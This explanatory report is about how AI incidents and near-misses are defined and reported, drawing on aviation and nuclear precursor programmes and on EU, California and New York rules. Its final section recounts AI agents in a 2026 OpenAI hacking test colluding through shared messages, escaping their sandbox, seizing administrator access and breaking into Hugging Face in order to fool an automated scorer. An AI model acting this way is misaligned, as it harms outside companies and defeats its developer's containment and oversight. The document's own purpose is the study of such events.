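# Disasters and near-misses as evidence for AI governance

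## What counts as a disaster and what counts as a near-miss

Engineers and regulators learn about a technology's dangers partly from theory and tests, and partly from what goes wrong in use. Some failures cause great harm, while others cause little or none because something interrupted them in time. Major accidents are rare in high-hazard industries such as aviation, nuclear power and chemicals, so these industries also collect events that could have done harm under slightly different circumstances. *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), from the US National Academy of Engineering, describes this practice. People working on AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use AI, have started to do the same. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection that opened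 in November 2020, held more than 1,200 incidents of harm or near-misses.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) noted that no consensus definition of an AI "incident" had emerged by July 2025, and adopted a working definition that covers both harmful events and near-misses. Ordinary usage is similarly broad, but some official definitions are much narrower, so two analysts can agree on every fact of an event and still classify it differently.

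### From hazard to disaster

*Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), a workbook from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, describes a man who slips on a patch of oil because of poor maintenance, poor housekeeping, a lack of supervision and managers with little commitment to safety. Suppose the oil has collected at the top of a staircase. The mechanic has not replaced the machine's worn seal, the cleaner has not mopped, and the supervisor has not walked the floor that morning. The man slips, but he catches the handrail and goes back to work.

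The leaking machine is a hazard, something that could cause harm. The skipped repair, the oily floor and the slip are precursors, which are events or conditions that are part of a chain that could lead to disaster. A barrier is anything that can stop the chain. Maintenance, cleaning and inspection were barriers that failed, but the last barrier, the handrail, held. If the feared outcome is a fatal fall, the event was a near-miss, because a chain that could have led to a death began but stopped before anyone died. If the rail had come away from the wall and the man had died, it would have been a disaster, an event in which the feared outcome occurred. With an AI system, the barriers might be a sandbox (a sealed computing environment for tests), a person who approves the system's actions, or a security team that notices an intrusion and shuts it down.

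The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) calls any event in the accident chain a precursor and reserves "near miss" for an almost complete chain, one that needed only one more event to end in an accident. A near-miss is then an especially severe precursor. This definition works well for staircases and reactors, where engineers know most of the steps, but it is hard to apply to a catastrophe that has never happened and whose steps are partly guesswork. For AI, it is more practical to call any chain that began and stopped a near-miss, and to judge separately how close it came to the feared outcome.

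Definitions also differ on what must have prevented the harm. An early working definition in the OECD's *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition*, published in 2023, counted an event as a near-miss only if circumstances, rather than safety measures, averted the harm. That would exclude the man who caught the handrail but include a man who fell and happened to land on a pile of sacks. The definition seems too narrow, but the distinction matters for evidence, because a rail that holds gives some reason to trust it next time, whereas the sacks may not be there. Near-miss records should therefore include what prevented the harm.

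### The OECD's five terms

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has gone furthest towards a common international vocabulary for AI. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) proposed five definitions after reviewing more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. They classified events first by whether harm was actual or potential, then by severity.

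| Term | Harm | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | Potential | The event could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | Potential | The event could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster |
| AI incident | Actual | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm |
| Serious AI incident | Actual | The harm is a death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious breach of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
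| AI disaster | Actual | A serious AI incident disrupts a whole community or society, and may strain or exceed what it can cope with unaided |

The four kinds of harm in an ordinary AI incident are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Harm to health includes psychological harm, and harm to property includes a company's financial or reputational losses. Harm during development also counts. Hoffmann's related "chain of harm" starts only when someone deploys the system, so it would leave out an accident during a laboratory's internal testing.

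Every AI disaster is a serious AI incident, and every serious AI incident is an AI incident. Near-misses are hazards, not incidents, because by definition the harm did not occur. Perset and Aranda attach no probability to "plausibly" and leave each jurisdiction to assess seriousness.

The expert group behind the definitions first ranked events as hazard, near-miss, incident and severe incident. It later folded near-misses into hazards because, as the OECD stocktaking explains, the experts saw no objective way to determine when a hazard had come close to causing an incident. Aviation has a commonly understood example of a near-miss, two aircraft that nearly collide, but AI has nothing comparable. In the group's own example, a self-driving car on sale with a known defect was a hazard, the same car running through an intersection without hitting anyone was a near-miss, and the same car causing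 harm was an incident. The 2024 definitions put the first two cases in the same class, although the second is much stronger evidence that the defect can kill.

Other schemes give more weight to potential harm. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in a taxonomy that the stocktaking summarises, rated an event in which a few people almost died as severe as one in which they did. The Health and Safety Executive likewise advises employers to set the depth of an investigation by the potential consequences and the chance of recurrence, not just the injury suffered. These schemes are useful for analysing risk, while the OECD's line is better suited to counting harm and is at least easier to apply.

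The meaning of "serious incident" varies between fields. In EU aviation rules it involves a high probability of an accident, so it is a kind of near-miss, while in the OECD's terms a serious AI incident may be one in which somebody has died.

### Naming the feared outcome first

If the man on the staircase catches the rail but breaks his wrist, the event is a near-miss when the feared outcome is a death, but not when it is an injury at work, because he was injured. Both descriptions are correct. "Near-miss" describes an event in relation to a particular outcome, so the label is incomplete without that outcome.

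An AI event can likewise be a harmful incident on one scale and a near-miss on a larger one. A break-in that loses a company money and trust is a harmful incident for that company, and may also be a near-miss for mass harm if the same chain of events could have reached hospitals or power grids. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the OECD's online monitor of AI events produced both classifications. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) labels the event an "AI incident", on the ground that the intrusion caused actual harm. Ten days later, the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), which covers that breach and others, used the label "AI hazard", on the ground that no harm had yet occurred. Software generates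 these labels, and the OECD does not treat them as its official view. Under the 2024 definitions, "incident" is the better label for what happened to the company. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, compared the event with a much larger outcome, writing that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (quoted in Globaia's *The Risks*, an online survey of AI dangers).

An analyst has to name the feared outcome before classifying an event, in enough detail that two people who disagree about AI would agree on whether the outcome had occurred. "An AI system disables a national power grid for a week" is specific enough, but "serious harm from AI" is too vague. The analyst can name several outcomes and classify the event separately for each.

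The outcome should be named before the event is labelled, because anyone who can choose the outcome afterwards can also choose the label. After a break-in, a company that wants to reassure its customers can choose theft of customer data as the outcome and truthfully report that it did not happen. A campaigner can choose human extinction and call almost any malfunction a near-miss. Naming the outcome in advance restrains the company. The campaigner is restrained by a different requirement, that a chain of events towards extinction had really begun. Someone who calls an event a near-miss for extinction should be able to list the steps that remained.

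### Warning shots

Writers on AI safety often call an event a "warning shot" when they take it as evidence of a much larger danger to come. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, an entry on a reference site written by specialists and volunteers, distinguishes two ways they use the phrase. The broad use covers any AI-caused event that inspires concern, including an attempted escape that the developer detects before it does any harm. The narrow use covers only events with disastrous consequences, such as mass death.

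AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) defines a warning shot narrowly as a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss) by making people more worried about future catastrophes. It uses "warning sign" for an event that raises concern with or without a catastrophe, and notes that people use all these terms inconsistently. Whether the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant counts as a warning shot depends on the definition. AISafety.info lists it as a notable one, but AI Impacts rates the harm as too small to measure, which rules it out under the narrow definition.

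A warning shot in the broad sense can be just a near-miss, while one in the narrow sense is a disaster for a limited outcome and a warning about a larger one. A politician who says that a government will act "after a warning shot" could therefore mean after an alarm that hurts nobody or after thousands of deaths.

Both uses also depend on how people react. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern criticizes the idea of a warning shot, arguing that it is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". When Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, threatened users in 2023, some people saw an early sign of manipulative AI, while others saw a minor bug that Microsoft could patch and were soon making memes and songs about it. On this view, people who promise to take a risk seriously after a warning shot are promising only to be convinced by whatever convinces them.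 Gwern adds that a weak system's first attempts will look incompetent, perhaps even adorable, so the earliest evidence will be the easiest to dismiss. People can also react to a near-miss in opposite ways, concluding either that it was frighteningly close or that the danger is overblown because nothing happened.

Gwern also rejects the narrow use outright, arguing that a shot that hits someone is just a shot. That part of the objection seems weaker, because an event can harm one target and warn of danger to another. The apparent contradiction goes away once we name both outcomes.

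The charge of circularity is harder to answer, but agreed criteria can narrow the dispute. People who disagree about AI risk can write down in advance which observations would count. One criterion might be that an AI system, without instruction, copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a computer outside its developer's control. Another might be that an AI agent gains administrator access to another company's live systems. Investigators can use logs and forensic work to settle whether either has happened. A written list would also answer Gwern's complaint that people who demand a warning shot hardly ever specify one. Real events may still not fit the criteria neatly. People may also agree that a criterion has been met but disagree about how much danger it shows, though that is a better argument to have than one about whether anything notable happened.

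### What the occurrence of harm can change

A second man slips on the same oil, misses the rail that the first man caught, and dies. The leak, the skipped repair and the absent supervisor are the same in both cases. The Health and Safety Executive says "pure luck" often decides whether unsafe conditions end in a near-miss or an accident, and it considers both equally valuable to investigate. Still, the death can change three things.

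The death can change the evidence about risk. If the two men differed only in luck, it adds little to what the first slip already showed about the workshop. But if the rail broke under a load that engineers expected it to bear, we learn much more, because the death exposes a weakness in a barrier everyone relied on.

Knowing the outcome can change how people judge the same conduct. Suppose a supervisor makes the same decisions on two mornings, and a man dies on only one of them. Observers who know about the death tend to judge the decisions more harshly, an error psychologists call outcome bias. They also tend to overrate how foreseeable the accident was, which is hindsight bias.

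Harm can change the political and legal response. A death brings a grieving family, reporters and perhaps a prosecutor, and it may force politicians to deal with a problem they had ignored. Harm can also make the facts harder to get. In the Health and Safety Executive's illustration, a worker may readily admit after a near-miss that they turned the wrong valve because the valves all look alike. If a colleague has been scalded, workers are more likely to say that nobody knows how it happened.

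## Which events without harm get reported

A disaster is harder to hide than a near-miss. If the man on the staircase dies, there is a body, an inquest and probably a story in the local paper, but if he catches the handrail, nobody else need know. An analyst therefore has a nearly complete list of disasters but a patchy list of near-misses. Whether a near-miss is on the list depends on who noticed it, whether the law required them to report it, and what they stood to lose by reporting it.

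The reporting gaps are probably worse for AI. An AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) could escape its sandbox during an overnight test and leave a trace only in the developer's logs. Public databases are unlikely to pick this up because they rely on news reports and public submissions (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). Companies' automated monitors miss incidents too. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited in the same paper, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

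### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident". Article 3(49) defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- (a) a death or serious harm to someone's health
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
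- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

An event is a serious incident only if it "leads to" one of the four results, so one that only comes close does not count. Limb (c) is the loosest, because a company can breach a legal obligation without injuring anyone. Unlawful handling of personal data might qualify, for example.

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, an online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, the provider must report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. The deadline is 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. This falls to 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption under limb (b) or a "widespread infringement". The provider can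 send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must also investigate the incident, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that some reports now go to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the office oversees most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

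The same package postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. It did not postpone Article 73, so the duty to report has formally applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed, so few providers are likely to have a clear duty to report under Article 73 before the end of 2027.

Under a separate duty in *Article 55*, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly the most capable models) must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

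The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines in days, which Article 55 does not. Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the Act. Its deadlines for the four kinds of harm match those in Article 73, and it adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including those in which a model copies out its own weights. This is the closest the EU rules come to requiring reports of near-misses, since a breach can be serious without injuring anyone.

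### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. They must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
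3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three parts of the definition all require harm. Under the first, stealing a frontier model's weights is not a critical safety incident until somebody is hurt, and by then it may be too late to do much about the copy. The second, which covers catastrophic risk, sets a very high bar. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer, summarises "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, crime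 committed autonomously by AI, or loss of control.

Only the fourth limb covers an event in which nobody is hurt. The exception for evaluations is sensible, because researchers often test whether a model will deceive them, and without the exception the state would receive a report every time a model did. The condition about increased risk is more of a problem, because the developer is the first to judge whether the deception was serious enough, and it has reasons to decide that it was not.

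Developers have 15 days to report an event to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which the California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes as law enforcement. A report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The public can also report incidents, according to the California Legislature. But the law exempts reports from public-records requests, so outside analysts may learn little from the system. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that the public might not be able to see what companies file.

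New York's RAISE Act originally tied reportable incidents to a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. As amended in 2026, it uses California's definition, including the part on deception. The agreed version that Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report incidents to the state and placed a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

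*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's request, recommended that developers and users report adverse events after a model's release. It pointed out that government monitoring in other fields collects reports of near-misses as well as harm. SB 53, which became law three months later, requires reports of a much narrower range of events.

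### Would a break-in have to be reported?

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent's hacking skills on its own computers. The agent finds a flaw in the sandbox, reaches the internet, logs in to another company's servers with a stolen password and copies some files. Engineers notice two days later and shut the agent down. Nobody is injured and no essential service stops. The case loosely resembles the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

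Article 73 almost certainly does not apply, because the agent is not a high-risk system on the EU market. Even if it were, the article would apply only if the break-in led to one of the four results. Copying customers' personal data might breach obligations that protect a fundamental right, and wrecking the servers might count as serious harm to property. Copying only source code would probably do neither.

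Article 55 fits better. A developer that has signed the Code of Practice would probably have to report the break-in within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach, unless an exemption for research puts internal tests outside the Act. Lawyers disagree about whether it does.

In California, the incident doesn't meet the first criterion because nobody took the model's weights, the second because the damage is far below the threshold, or the third because nobody was hurt. Whether it meets the fourth depends on how the agent got out. The developer may have to report the incident if the agent falsified its logs to hide what it was doing, but if the agent only used a flaw that the engineers had overlooked, it may not have deceived anyone. The exception for evaluations might not help the developer, because a test of hacking skills is not obviously "designed to elicit" deception.

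| Rule | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline | Recipient | Is the break-in reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Yes, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | National authority or AI Office | Almost certainly not |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Usually, but the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 5 days for a breach under the Code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Probably |
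| California, SB 53 | Yes, except for deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | Only if the agent deceived its developer |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | 72 hours | State of New York | Same as California, from January 2027 |

Under the American rules, an agent that escapes and does $100 million of damage without deceiving anyone could fall outside all four limbs, while one that falsifies a log and does no damage could fall within the fourth. The emphasis on deception has some logic, because a model that deceives its monitors may also be hiding other events. But a break-in at another company is important evidence about containment, whether or not the agent deceived anyone. A legislature could close the gap by adding a limb for any case in which a model gains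 unauthorised access to systems outside its developer's control.

Ordinary data-breach laws may still require the victim to notify someone. But a breach notice mainly covers what the intruder took, and the victim may not know that the intruder was an AI agent.

### How many countries cover near-misses

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, used public information to assess how well 24 countries were prepared for risks from frontier AI as of 31 August 2026. About a quarter had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses, compared with about two-thirds for setting and updating standards. The measure combines incident reporting with near-miss sharing, so the share of countries whose rules specifically cover near-misses could be smaller. More than half of the sample are high-income countries, which were better prepared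 overall, so the figure may also overstate how common these arrangements are worldwide.

A country that requires AI companies to report to the government may still not collect evidence of near-misses. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for instance, require companies to report illegal content, which is different from reporting that an agent nearly escaped. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near-misses anywhere, whereas mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of their own.

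### How aviation collects near-misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending towards Dulles airport near Washington when it hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and thought they could descend to 1,800 feet, which was too low for the terrain ahead. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

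The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. The programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who sees something go wrong sends NASA a report. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may call the reporter for more detail. They then remove anything that could identify the reporter, and send back the part of the form with their name to the reporter as proof of filing. The anonymised account goes into a database that anyone can search. If the hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts people who can fix it.

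Reporters also get limited immunity. With certain exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports in enforcement. If it learns of a violation some other way, a pilot who filed a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA can still record the violation. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. Because it excludes accidents, the immunity mostly rewards people for reporting near-misses, which the FAA might otherwise never hear about.

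The system has received more than two million reports, according to Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They also describe how the US railway regulator tried to copy it with a confidential close-call system, again run by NASA. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality and a trusted operator were evidently not enough, and Wei and Heim attribute much of aviation's success to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

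AI might turn out more like the railways. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. They have almost no labour unions, whereas unions help run one of the FAA's other voluntary programmes. AI also causes harm in many industries, so the people who see a near-miss may have no common profession or regulator.

### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim compared nine industries: aviation, rail, nuclear power, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, workplace safety and healthcare. In a hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another healthcare estimate, near-misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody knows whether these ratios hold for AI, but if they do even roughly, a law that covers only serious harm misses most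 of the available evidence.

Mandatory reporting in these industries generally covers severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries, while near-miss reporting is usually voluntary. Mandates can work well. One study found that when US states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by about 10%.

But companies can avoid reporting if a mandate is poorly worded. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also stolen the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by about 13% in states that closed this loophole. Carmakers took advantage of vague rules on reporting defects by denying that problems were related to safety, and one manufacturer later recalled cars for the same issues the regulator had identified. The phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk"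 in SB 53 seems at least as easy to dispute.

Whether reporters need anonymity depends on who they are and what they fear. An engineer who reports a colleague's mistake may fear losing their job, so anonymity can help. Companies that must report usually report openly or confidentially, because the regulator has to know whom to question. Legal protection can matter as much as anonymity. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for use in court.

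Wei and Heim found few systems that try both to punish harm and to learn from mistakes, because the two aims need opposite designs. People are less candid when reporting to a body that can fine them. This suggests two channels for AI: mandatory reports of serious harm to a regulator, and confidential reports of near-misses to a body that has no power to punish. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues similarly recommend mandatory reporting for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reporting for lesser ones.

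But severity of harm is a poor basis for choosing between mandatory and confidential reporting when the feared outcome is a catastrophe. An agent's escape may do no damage and still be one of the most informative events of the year, and a developer that expects bad publicity has little reason to report it voluntarily. Reporting should therefore be mandatory for some near-misses, defined by what the system did, such as gaining access to another company's servers. Everything else could go through the confidential channel.

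### Too many reports, or too few

A broad duty to report near-misses could overwhelm the agency that receives the reports. Language models constantly make small errors, and almost any of them could have caused harm in some setting. Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad or ambiguous rules can either discourage reporting or fill the system with poor-quality data. Staff who have to read thousands of complaints about wrong answers may overlook the one about an agent that disabled its own monitoring. Listing specific reportable events also helps with this problem, because developers can check the list quickly and the agency can use it to sort reports.

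Fear of liability discourages companies from reporting near-misses. A written account of a near-miss is evidence that the company knew about a danger, and a plaintiff's lawyer may ask for it after a later accident. Wei and Heim note that some firms respond by keeping fewer records. A badly designed duty to report could therefore leave investigators with less evidence than before.

An organisation's response to one report also affects whether it gets the next. In July 2026, the High Court in London recorded that two non-existent legal authorities had appeared in submissions for the Crown Prosecution Service, possibly because someone had used generative AI. The error came to light before the main hearing, and the prosecution service apologised and checked 78 other cases that the same lawyer had handled. An opinion piece on Apolitical, a website for public servants, calls this response proportionate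 but notes that it doesn't show whether other lawyers work the same way. It also warns that if managers treat every disclosure as misconduct, the most valuable warnings will stay hidden.

Reports of near-misses can rise even as a company becomes safer, because the number of reports depends on both how many near-misses happen and what share of them people report. Suppose a company has 200 near-misses in a year and its staff report 10% of them, which makes 20 reports. The company then fixes half of the causes and promises not to punish anyone who reports a near-miss. The next year it has 100 near-misses and staff report 60% of them, so the number of reports triples to 60 even though the number of near-misses has halved.

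An analyst who sees only the two totals cannot tell this apart from a company that is becoming more dangerous. It helps to know whether the reporting rules changed and whether people were using the system more, but an independent search is more useful. If auditors check a sample of the company's logs and find ten near-misses, six of which staff had already reported, the reporting rate is probably around 60%, and 60 reports would correspond to about 100 events. With only ten events, this estimate is rough. The estimated total will also be too low if the events that staff fail to report are the hardest to find in the logs, which is quite likely when the system under investigation can alter the logs.

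## Judging how close an event came to catastrophe

An analyst who receives a report of a near-miss knows that a dangerous chain began and stopped, but not how close it came to the feared outcome. To judge that, the analyst can take four steps:

1. Name the feared outcome.
2. Lay out the whole chain, including the steps that did not happen.
3. List the barriers, and record which failed, which held and which never faced a test.
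4. Estimate the chance that the remaining barriers would have failed too.

The result is the conditional probability of disaster, meaning the chance that the feared outcome follows once the precursor has occurred.

The man who slipped on the oily staircase caught the handrail, but the feared outcome was a fatal fall. If one in five people who slip there miss the rail, and one in 50 of those who miss it die, the chance that a slip there ends in death is 1/5 × 1/50, or 1 in 250. Although the man caught the rail, the analyst doesn't set the chance of missing it to zero, because then every near-miss would score zero.

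### The precursor programme for nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a version of this procedure since 1979. In 1978, a committee that had reviewed a major study of reactor risk recommended analysing precursors as they occurred. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down the following March, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme that summer. According to the National Academy of Engineering, the programme mainly aimed to estimate the risk from all US reactors together, not to grade individual plants.

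The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Plant operators send the NRC reports of certain events. A contractor fully reviews 100 to 200 of these a year, and the first screening removes about 85% of reports. An analyst begins a detailed analysis with a computer model of the plant, which covers the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that could damage the reactor core. The analyst marks whatever failed as failed and gives everything else its usual chance of failing, even if it worked during the event. The analyst also considers whether the crew could have repaired something or cooled the core another way. A second analyst checks the work, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment on any event that qualifies as a precursor.

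If something set off an emergency, such as a loss of outside power, the model gives a conditional core damage probability. If a safety system was broken but no emergency occurred, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if either figure is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress and has a target of none per year. Ordinary precursors are much more common, and the NRC recorded 149 in one ten-year period.

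In February 1996, for example, an electrical fault during a storm cut off outside power to a reactor at the Catawba plant in South Carolina. For almost two and a half hours, a faulty breaker kept one emergency generator from supplying power. The NRC put the conditional core damage probability at 2 in 1,000. Suppose, for illustration, that the other generator had a 4% chance of failing in that time, and that the crew then had a 5% chance of not restoring power soon enough. Multiplying the two gives 0.2%, or 2 in 1,000. The real model adds up the probabilities of many such combinations of failures.

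The NRC does not list Three Mile Island as a significant precursor because the feared outcome, core damage, actually happened there, which makes the event a disaster with respect to that outcome.

### The hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

On 16 February 2002, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio began a refuelling shutdown that included an inspection of the nozzles through which control rods pass into the reactor vessel's lid. Nuclear Engineering International's *Cracked nozzles lead to corrosion* reports that FirstEnergy, the plant's operator, found that three of the nozzles had cracked and leaked coolant. When workers cleared away the deposits left by the leak, they found that boric acid in the coolant had eaten a hole through about 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining roughly a centimetre thick was holding in the pressure, and it had not been designed to do so.

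If the lining had burst, coolant would have poured out of the reactor. Emergency pumps would have injected water from a tank and, once the tank ran low, reused the water that had collected in a sump at the bottom of the building. But debris could have clogged the sump, and the high-pressure pumps might have failed while recirculating the water. Because the lining held after the steel failed, the event didn't test the sump or the pumps.

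The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimated that the combined faults raised the probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000, six times the threshold for a significant precursor. The analysts had to consider the faults together because a burst lid would have made the plant depend on the sump and pumps, which were also faulty. Even with a detailed model of the plant, they took almost three years to publish the final figure.

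The figure is for core damage. A release of radiation that harmed the public would have required further barriers to fail. By this measure, Davis-Besse came closer to disaster in 1985, though photographs of the hole might suggest otherwise. In that event, also a significant precursor, the plant lost its normal supply of cooling water to the steam generators, and an operator's error cut off the emergency supply. The NRC estimated a 1 in 100 chance of core damage.

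FirstEnergy later concluded that staff had relied heavily on their belief that the nozzles were unlikely to leak. The staff knew that cracks would appear eventually, but expected them at older plants first. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the NRC replied that unacceptable events always have a low probability, and that the company had acted as if this one "can't happen".

### How much worse could it have been?

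Most fields have nothing like the NRC's plant models. In *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* (2019), Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for the insurance industry, suggests a method that needs less data. After an accident, people mostly imagine how it could have gone better ("if only he had braked"), which psychologists call an upward counterfactual. Woo argues that analysts should also deliberately imagine how it could have gone worse, which is a downward counterfactual. History is only one of the ways events could have gone, so a record of actual losses leaves out disasters that almost happened.

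The tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011 also flooded Fukushima Daini, a second plant a few miles down the coast. Daini still had one working connection to the power grid, and its workers laid miles of heavy cable by hand to restore cooling in time. A downward counterfactual might remove that last connection. The change is small, and it is believable because the plant had already lost its other lines.

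An analyst who imagines enough changes to an event can make even a blown fuse end in catastrophe, and there is no natural place to stop. Extra details can make a story more convincing while making it less likely, so one safeguard is to give each change a reason and a probability. If each change independently has a 1 in 10 chance, a chain of five has a 1 in 100,000 chance.

Long chains of events still matter if there are many of them. Two hundred separate chains leading to the same disaster, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance, give a combined chance of about 1 in 500. The analyst therefore has to estimate how many chains there are and also describe the most frightening one.

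### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The main model was an unreleased research prototype, but OpenAI also tested the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, although they could download software from an internal package service.

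Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of its models. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave each other messages on the package service and use flaws in it to reach the internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened next. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, and spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden text without solving the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly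 to learn how the scorer worked and fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack was unnecessary.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on the package service asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an OpenAI team notices the messages and the internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the package service |
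| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents' traffic crashes the service; staff discover the takeover and rebuild the service, which also wipes the message board |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that were exposed online |
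| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems, until the company locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and an alert prompts an investigation |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and then the public |

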